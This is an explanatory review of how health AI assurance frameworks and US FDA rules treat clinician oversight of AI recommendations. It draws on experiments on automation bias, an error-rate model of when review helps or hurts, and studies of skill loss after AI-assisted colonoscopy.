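# Health AI assurance frameworks and how they treat human oversight of clinical recommendations

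## What health AI assurance checks and what human oversight is meant to do

Health AI assurance gathers and checks evidence that an AI system is acceptably safe and effective for a stated medical use. Much of it concerns decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a test to order or a drug. The clinician usually makes the final decision. Most rules for such software rely on this by calling for human oversight, in which a person reviews the AI output and can reject or correct it before or after it takes effect. Toro-Tobon notes in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This recommendation assumes that clinicians with full workloads will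 reliably catch the errors.

Several steps can separate a model's output from a patient's treatment. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes an antibiotic-ordering system that researchers tested in American hospitals in four trials under the name INSPIRE. Extended-spectrum antibiotics also work against many bacteria that resist standard ones. When a doctor starts to order one for a patient with pneumonia, the software uses more than 60 pieces of information about the patient and the hospital to estimate the risk that a resistant organism is causing the infection. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard drug. The doctor can override the prompt for any reason.

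If the prompt is wrong for this patient and the doctor follows it, the patient may spend two or three days on a drug that does not work, because laboratory cultures take 48 to 72 hours. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking delays in effective treatment to 20% higher mortality in severe infections with Gram-negative bacteria, a large class that includes *E. coli*. Overriding a correct prompt exposes the patient to the side effects of a broader drug than he needs and slightly increases antibiotic resistance.

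So a wrong output can be harmless if somebody catches it, and a correct one can be wasted or even harmful. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) points out that correct recommendations may cause harm if they send more patients for referral than the clinics can see. The paper traces risk through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the model's behaviour, the staff's handling of the output, the change in care, and the harm. Accuracy figures describe only the second stage, the model's behaviour.

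### Four claims that need different evidence

A hospital considering such a system has four claims to weigh: that the model is accurate, that it is accurate at that hospital, that clinicians make better decisions with it, and that patients have better outcomes when it is used.

Evidence of accuracy comes from technical validation, in which researchers compare a model's outputs with known answers, without clinicians acting on the outputs. Three very common measures can be defined with an invented example in which 100 of 1,000 patients have a resistant infection. A model flags 80 of those 100 as high risk, along with 90 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of unaffected patients that it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 80 out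 of 170, or 47%.

At another hospital, only 20 patients in 1,000 have a resistant infection. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same there, it flags 16 true cases and 98 false ones. Its positive predictive value drops to 14%, so about six flags in seven are false alarms. The developer (the organisation that makes the system) could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity to both hospitals.

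Those two figures may also shift in practice. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues note that local bacteria, resistance patterns, drug lists and workflows vary between hospitals, so they want independent validation and local calibration before deployment. Local validation means testing a model on the patients and data of the deploying organisation, which is the hospital, clinic or health system that puts the software into use. The results of one round may not hold over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model whose positive predictive value declined over time as false positives increased. The model is in national use at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US service members.

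Testing whether software helps clinicians make better decisions requires studying clinicians who use it, and much of the research does not do this. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues, one of whom works for a vendor, found ten eligible studies of antibiotic AI for hospitalised adults. Three ran the software over old records. In the largest, covering 29,508 adults with sepsis, the model would have chosen too narrow a drug in 7.3% of cases, against 9.4% for the doctors, but it would also have used broad-spectrum drugs more often. Four more studies compared the software's recommendations with the decisions of doctors working without it. One of them reported 96.1% agreement between 94 physicians and the software, counting a match with any of the treatments it recommended. That is reassuring about the recommendations, but it is little evidence of whether the software improves decisions, because a system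 that always agreed with its users would not change what they decide.

Only three of the ten studies used the software in real care, and they offer some direct evidence about patients. In a Taiwanese randomised trial, 11.5% of patients died within 14 days when their clinicians had access to the AI, compared with 15.1% when they did not. The reviewers rated the certainty of the mortality evidence as low. The three studies covered different infections and used different designs, and the Taiwanese trial had a high risk of bias, mainly because it took some outcomes from surveys of clinicians who knew which group they were in.

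The INSPIRE trials go further than most because they randomised whole hospitals and followed both prescribing and patients. Gohil and colleagues separately analysed the 36,861 trial patients with cancer, whose doctors tend to prescribe broader-spectrum antibiotics. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days fell by 17% to 27%, depending on the infection, with no evidence of more transfers to intensive care or longer stays. This is good evidence for the programme as a whole but weaker evidence for the software, because the hospitals with the prompt also gave doctors education and personal feedback on their prescribing. The fall in antibiotic use also doesn't show whether doctors overrode the right prompts.

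### Who does the checking

Several kinds of organisation share the work of assurance, each checking a different part. Device regulators such as the FDA decide whether products that count as medical devices can be sold. They judge each product against its intended use, which is the developer's statement of what the software is for, who uses it and on which patients. Rules for electronic health records can also cover tools supplied within the record system, including some that device regulators don't review.

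The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has issued AI guidance. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) lists it among the documents that turn broad principles into oversight committees, incident reporting and monitoring. Standards bodies publish practices for other organisations to adopt. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) cites as examples ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI standard, and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls for organisations to document who is responsible for human oversight. The paper adds that professional bodies and liability law also provide oversight, since they shape what a doctor may delegate and who is held responsible for a bad decision.

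*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* assigns procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response to the deploying organisation. Under its division of duties, developers define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates, while clinicians interpret the output for the individual patient. The organisation has so many duties because a doctor performing an endoscopy cannot inspect the training data or notice alone that a model's performance is drifting. One weakness of this arrangement is that it may be nobody's job to show that clinicians catch the model's mistakes, even if the developer has shown that the model is accurate and the hospital has shown that it is accurate locally.

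### Forms of oversight, and automation bias

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign and train people to do. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a clinician's name on an order is weak evidence that oversight was effective.

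In medicine, oversight mostly takes one of three forms. The strictest is approval before action, where nothing happens until a clinician agrees, as when a radiologist corrects and signs a report that an AI system drafted. A less strict form is alert with response, in which the software interrupts when it detects something and the clinician accepts or dismisses the alert. The INSPIRE prompt works this way. The third form is review afterwards. For example, a senior radiologist audits past readings, or a safety officer monitors the pooled results for drift.

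Approval before action takes clinician time on every case. Review afterwards covers far more cases for the same effort, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it detects individual harm late. Alerts save time because the software shows nothing for most patients, but clinicians may start to assume that no alert means no problem, which may be wrong. For example, the INSPIRE software assessed a patient's risk only when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug, so a doctor who chose a standard drug for a high-risk patient got no warning.

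Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard terms for the two kinds of error it causes. Doctors make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, such as withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert, and an omission error when they miss a problem the system did not flag, such as a dangerous dose. Carelessness does not fully explain the bias, since some people in earlier experiments followed wrong advice even after opening all the information that would have shown it was wrong.

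Clinicians also have ordinary reasons to accept an AI tool's output. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, while the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and being liable for a late cancer diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer in this position needs knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene.

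### When review removes errors and when it adds them

Whether review helps depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the model's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician rejects or corrects. Let *w* be the wrong override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the clinician replaces with a wrong decision. Then:

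final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term counts the model's errors that slip past the clinician, and the second counts the errors that the clinician introduces.

If *e* = 5% and *w* = 2%, the model gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and 950 right, and clinicians turn 19 of the 950 correct ones into errors. These figures are illustrative.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | No review | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 30% |
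|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors that get through | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Correct advice wrongly overridden | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Final errors | 50 | 39 | 54 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 49 | 34 |

Review removes 11 errors at a catch rate of 60% but adds four at 30%, so at the lower rate the patients as a group would have done better if the software had acted alone. The break-even catch rate is *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 38% here.

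The bottom row of the table shows that clinicians override 4.9% of recommendations in the helpful case and 3.4% in the harmful one. A hospital that counts overrides as evidence of working oversight could not tell from either rate alone which case it was in. Separating overrides that catch errors from wrong overrides requires knowing the right answer. In interviews for *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, one clinician dismissed the pilot system's choice of antibiotic as "very far-fetched". The clinician may well have been right, but a log entry would record only the rejection.

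A more accurate model makes the reviewer's job harder. With *e* at 1% and *w* still at 2%, a clinician who caught every model error would still leave about 20 final errors, compared with 10 without review. The catch rate will probably also fall as models improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are juggling several tasks near the end of a shift.

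The formula makes four simplifying assumptions. It assumes that every caught error leads to a right decision, though a doctor may reject one wrong drug and pick another. It applies a single catch rate to all errors, though the model and the clinician may make mistakes on the same cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes that correlation in its mathematical model. The formula also assumes that each case has one right answer. Of 100 patients with a true 8% risk of resistant infection, about eight will have one, but a standard drug is arguably reasonable advice for all 100. Finally, it counts an untreated infection and an unnecessarily broad antibiotic as equal errors.

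The formula also leaves out how clinicians perform without AI. If the same clinicians would have made 70 errors unaided, then 54 with the software is an improvement, even though the software alone would have made 50. If they would have made 45, the software has made care worse. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, which *READY or Not* (2026) cites, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so a study that compares the combination with only the clinician or only the software can make it look better than it is. Lyell and colleagues had their 120 medical students also prescribe without alerts. Compared with that baseline, the students missed fewer prescribing errors when they received correct alerts and more when they received faulty ones.

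## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Override logs cannot show what share of wrong recommendations clinicians catch, so researchers write wrong advice or use cases whose correct answers they already know. They show the advice to clinicians and count how often the clinicians still reach the right answer. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are written case descriptions with the patient's history, examination findings and test results.

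### Errors that researchers planted

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models such as ChatGPT can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

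Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each came from, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next tests. Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

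These scores don't show how often clinicians caught the AI's errors. They average over all six cases, and according to the trial's entry on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, a reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, it scored only about 62% for the leading diagnosis on the three with wrong advice.

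The trial also had no group working without AI. This matters because the physicians with flawed advice lacked the correct answer that the other group could read. Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but some of it would probably have appeared even if every physician had spotted the errors and ignored them.

An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), measured how often radiologists catch wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the right grade 19.8%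 of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8%, and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time.

Those catch rates are strict, since a reader who rejected the wrong grade but picked another wrong one counts as a miss. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high. In practice, this would mean unnecessary follow-up for healthy women.

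*Automation Bias in Mammography* does not include unaided readings, so some of the 12 mammograms may just have been difficult. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include them, but the study is small. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI markings and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

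Experience therefore seems to protect clinicians against wrong AI advice, but the two experiments disagree on how much, and 30 readings per group is a very small sample. A hospital would be unwise to assume that a catch rate measured with senior specialists also holds for a junior doctor on a night shift.

### One study in the error formula

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments with enough published data to fill in the whole error formula. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported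 CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers, and the physicians did not know that there would be any.

The published counts make it possible to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at the start:

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
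| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, so *e* is 12.5%. The physicians caught 31 of those 92, so *c* is 34%. Of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, 67 ended wrong, so *w* is 10.4%. The formula then gives:

0.125 × 0.66 + 0.875 × 0.104 = 17.4%

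With CORA, the physicians got 128 answers wrong, as the table shows. They got 215 wrong on their own, so CORA clearly helped them. But CORA alone would have got 92 wrong, so the physicians' review added 36 errors. To match CORA alone, they would have needed to catch 73% of its mistakes.

Most of the damage came from physicians rejecting correct advice. In 61 of the 67 wrong overrides, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's right one. The table also shows that catching CORA's errors depended heavily on already knowing the answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right at first rejected its answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%), while those who had been wrong at first never reached the right answer.

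A better model might not have solved this. The physicians saw CORA running on Llama-4 Scout. Running on the stronger GPT-5, it reached 93.0% accuracy on the larger question set from which Chanda and colleagues drew the study's questions. If physicians caught every error this version made but rejected its correct answers as often as they did in the study, 9.7% of answers would be wrong after review, compared with 7.0% without it. This is a risk rather than a forecast, because physicians might well reject fewer correct answers.

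These results don't show that a clinic should take dermatologists out of the decision. The exam-style questions each had one right answer, and the researchers used only those for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, under half of the original set. With real patients, someone has to notice when none of the listed options fits.

### Why explanations did not restore accuracy

An intuitive way to help clinicians catch wrong advice is to show them how the software produced it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the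 researchers had deliberately biased. Roughly half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

| Condition | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment does not rule out a small benefit. But even the top of that range is well below the 11.3-point drop the biased model caused.

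Jabbour offered a reason in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*: the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the X-ray the model relied on, but judging whether that patch is good evidence for pneumonia takes much the same skill as reading the X-ray, so a clinician who is unsure about the X-ray will probably be unsure about the highlight too.

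Explanations may not add much when the model is right, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the regions that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

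Physicians had trouble judging CORA's citations, even though a language model's written reasons and cited sources ought to be easier to check than a heatmap. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Because CORA's answers were wrong in all these cases, no source could really have supported them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without settling the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

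The effect is large, but the numbers are small and the cause is uncertain. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so the answer may have already persuaded some of them, who then read the passages generously. Settling this would take an experiment that randomly varies citation quality.

### Physicians with and without a language model

The 61 rejected correct answers suggest that clinicians' failure to use correct advice is also a problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference tools, and the others had only the usual tools. The researchers did not alter GPT-4's output. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to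 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The physicians may have ignored some excellent advice, but the comparison with GPT-4 alone was not quite fair to them. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, and eight of the 50 had never used such a tool. Some may never have seen the answers for which GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That score also comes from just three runs through the same few cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians without AI runs from 2 to 30 points.

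Later trials have found more benefit from giving physicians a language model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial by Goh's group, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about managing patients, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, diagnosis improved over conventional resources both when the AI gave its opinion first and when it gave a second opinion. So the earlier finding that access to a language model doesn't help physicians no longer holds in general. However, physicians with the model still do not reliably outperform the model alone, and the physicians using CORA did not outperform CORA alone.

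### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but planted errors still misled physicians who had taken the 20-hour course in Pakistan. This is good evidence that such a course is not enough on its own. All 44 physicians had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Showing uncertainty has better support. Dratsch had recommended displaying the AI's confidence as a safeguard. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. They received six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and, for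 each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is probably the most promising result so far, but the traffic light's colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families. In effect, the physicians got a second opinion on the advice, and the trial does not separate its effect from that of the general reminder about accuracy. The errors were also inserted by people, and other models may spot these more easily than errors that language models make themselves, because different models can make the same mistakes. The light could then be green for a wrong answer, which might be worse than having no light.

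Another option is for the software to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians in nine American states made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were when working alone. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered, but clinicians became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Missed treatment increased only among clinicians new to AI, so training might help. The test was also easier for the software than real use, where it has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

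There is less evidence on whether it helps clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Every physician in the CORA study did so, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Since nobody saw CORA's answer first, the study cannot show whether committing helped. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found that clinicians did better with either one than with conventional resources, but that result is for overall diagnostic performance, not for cases with planted errors.

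Going first also creates a problem if the clinician then shares their reasoning with the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this with 61 published case records and 21 model configurations. The models' lists of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 65.8% of simulations before the models saw the clinician's reasoning, and in 93.5% afterwards. Expert reasoning made every configuration more likely to include the correct diagnosis, while misleading reasoning made 14 of the 21 significantly less likely to include it. A doctor who enters a mistaken theory may therefore get a response that appears to confirm it. For an independent check, it makes sense for clinicians to get the model's diagnoses before sharing their own.

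### Whether vignettes resemble real care

Participants in these experiments aren't treating patients, so they can't re-examine anyone or wait a day to see how the illness develops, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong. They might take more care in a clinic. The experiments also planted errors in half of the cases in Pakistan and 30% of the main set of mammograms, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 5% of advice were wrong and each error fooled physicians just as often, the 14-point loss in the Pakistani trial would shrink to about 1.4 points.

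That last assumption is doubtful because rare errors are easier to miss. Other features of the experiments also make clinicians look better than they would in ordinary practice. The Pakistani physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and knew they were in a study. Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial on Jabbour's experiment quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, expected ordinary time pressure to make errors from automation bias worse. I think vignettes overstate the total harm from wrong advice and may understate how often clinicians miss any single error.

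*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers gave a random half of certain physicians' patients access to a chatbot before the appointment. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and the physicians' decisions moved in the same directions. So AI advice can shift real decisions even when it reaches the doctor through the patient. Some doctors may have been accommodating their patients' requests, so the shift isn't necessarily automation bias.

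By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found little sign that physicians had absorbed a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot from those of physicians who didn't, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. These results suggest that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but they are weaker evidence of good oversight, because a doctor who never changes a decision in response to the AI will ignore its good advice as well as its bad advice.

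Neither trial measured how often clinicians caught wrong advice, because neither separated right advice from wrong. Planting dangerous errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, so a field study has to wait for the software to make its own mistakes and then have experts identify them. Simulated consultations are a compromise. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, which is closer to clinical practice than reading a written case. The researchers again saw signs of over-reliance.

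### Loss of unaided skill

The CORA physicians caught errors only when they knew the answer themselves. If regular use of AI weakens that knowledge, physicians will catch fewer errors over time, even if the software never changes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for marking possible polyps, then used it on some days and not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients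 before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A drop that size would matter, because higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers. But this was an observational before-and-after study that did not include comparison centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been different, and the endoscopists may have been more rushed. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so this second possibility can't be checked. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out this omission and suspects that differences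 between the patient groups remain even after the statistical adjustment.

The study's results for colonoscopies with AI fit these rival explanations rather well. In the later period, these procedures found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Lost skill could explain this only if it outweighed any help from the software, whereas a change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection both with and without AI. Against these explanations, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and the decline persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age.

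A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the percentage of patients found to have at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, but some of the inexperienced endoscopists did very few procedures in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest decline.

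Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once people get used to working without AI. Even a temporary loss would matter during a software outage, when doctors who rely on AI every day suddenly have to do without it.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues studied a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, a situation closer to the Polish one. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide some loss of skill.

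*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in *Endoscopy*, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. It notes that the rooms without AI had higher detection rates for larger adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, and suggests that the software may draw endoscopists' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study matched patients statistically rather than randomising them, so the rooms may have received different patients. If the letter is right, though, the adenoma detection rate could rise while protection against cancer gets worse, and a hospital tracking only that rate would not notice.

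## The US exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review

Software that marks polyps analyses images, so under US law it is a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence before a developer sells it. Much other decision support works from typed notes, test results and guidelines, and some of it needs no FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including decision support that lets a clinician check the basis for its advice. The clinician's ability to review the advice is therefore part of the legal reason the FDA does not review this software.

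The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and its text is in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current version of the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets that text. Developers apply the criteria to their own products. They can ask the FDA for a determination if they are unsure, but they don't have to.

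### The four criteria

A software function is exempt only if it meets all four criteria. The FDA looks at each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. The examples below come from the guidance.

| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
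| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses symptoms, test results and practice guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| 3. Supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Gives recommendations to patients |
| 4. Is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations | Ranks cancer drugs and identifies the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full study reports |

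Under the first criterion, the FDA still regulates the mammography and brain-scan software used in the experiments, while a chatbot that reads a doctor's typed notes can be exempt. The criterion is at best a rough guide to risk, since a wrong drug recommendation based on text can do as much damage as a missed finding on a scan.

The FDA interprets "recommendations" in the third criterion narrowly, as information and options that inform a decision. Software that offers a ranked list of treatments therefore meets the criterion. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or specifies which treatment to use does not, although the 2026 guidance makes the consequences of failing it less strict.

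### Independent review of the basis

To meet the fourth criterion, a developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The aim is for the professional not to "rely primarily" on the software when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

The FDA recommends that developers give the clinician four kinds of information:

- the intended use, including which clinicians and which patients the software is for
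- the inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need
- a plain account of development and validation, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can see whether the software suits their patients
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including unknowns such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data

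Developers can put the first three in the labelling, which a busy doctor may not open during a consultation. Only the facts about the individual patient have to appear in the software's output. The 2026 guidance sensibly advises developers to avoid information overload, put what matters most to the decision first, and make further detail available. Developers can also take a different approach if it enables independent review.

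The guidance gives the example of software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarizes its performance. The FDA would still regulate it because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the software uses, gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and doesn't tell the clinician which variables most influenced the recommendations.

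The developer could remove all of these obstacles to checking the advice by disclosing more, without testing whether a clinician can use the disclosures to spot a wrong recommendation.

### Changes between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous final guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about software that gives a single answer. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that the agency then considered the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the third criterion. The FDA reasoned that automation bias may occur when software gives a clinician one answer instead of a list of options. The 2022 guidance also dropped an earlier draft's category for devices the FDA would choose not to regulate because of their risk level, according to the National Law Review.

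*FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, by the law firm King & Spalding, argued that the FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee thought the conditions were holding back new products.

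The statute's clause on recommendations mentions neither urgency nor the number of options. Urgency fits the fourth criterion much better, because a clinician without enough time cannot review the basis for a recommendation.

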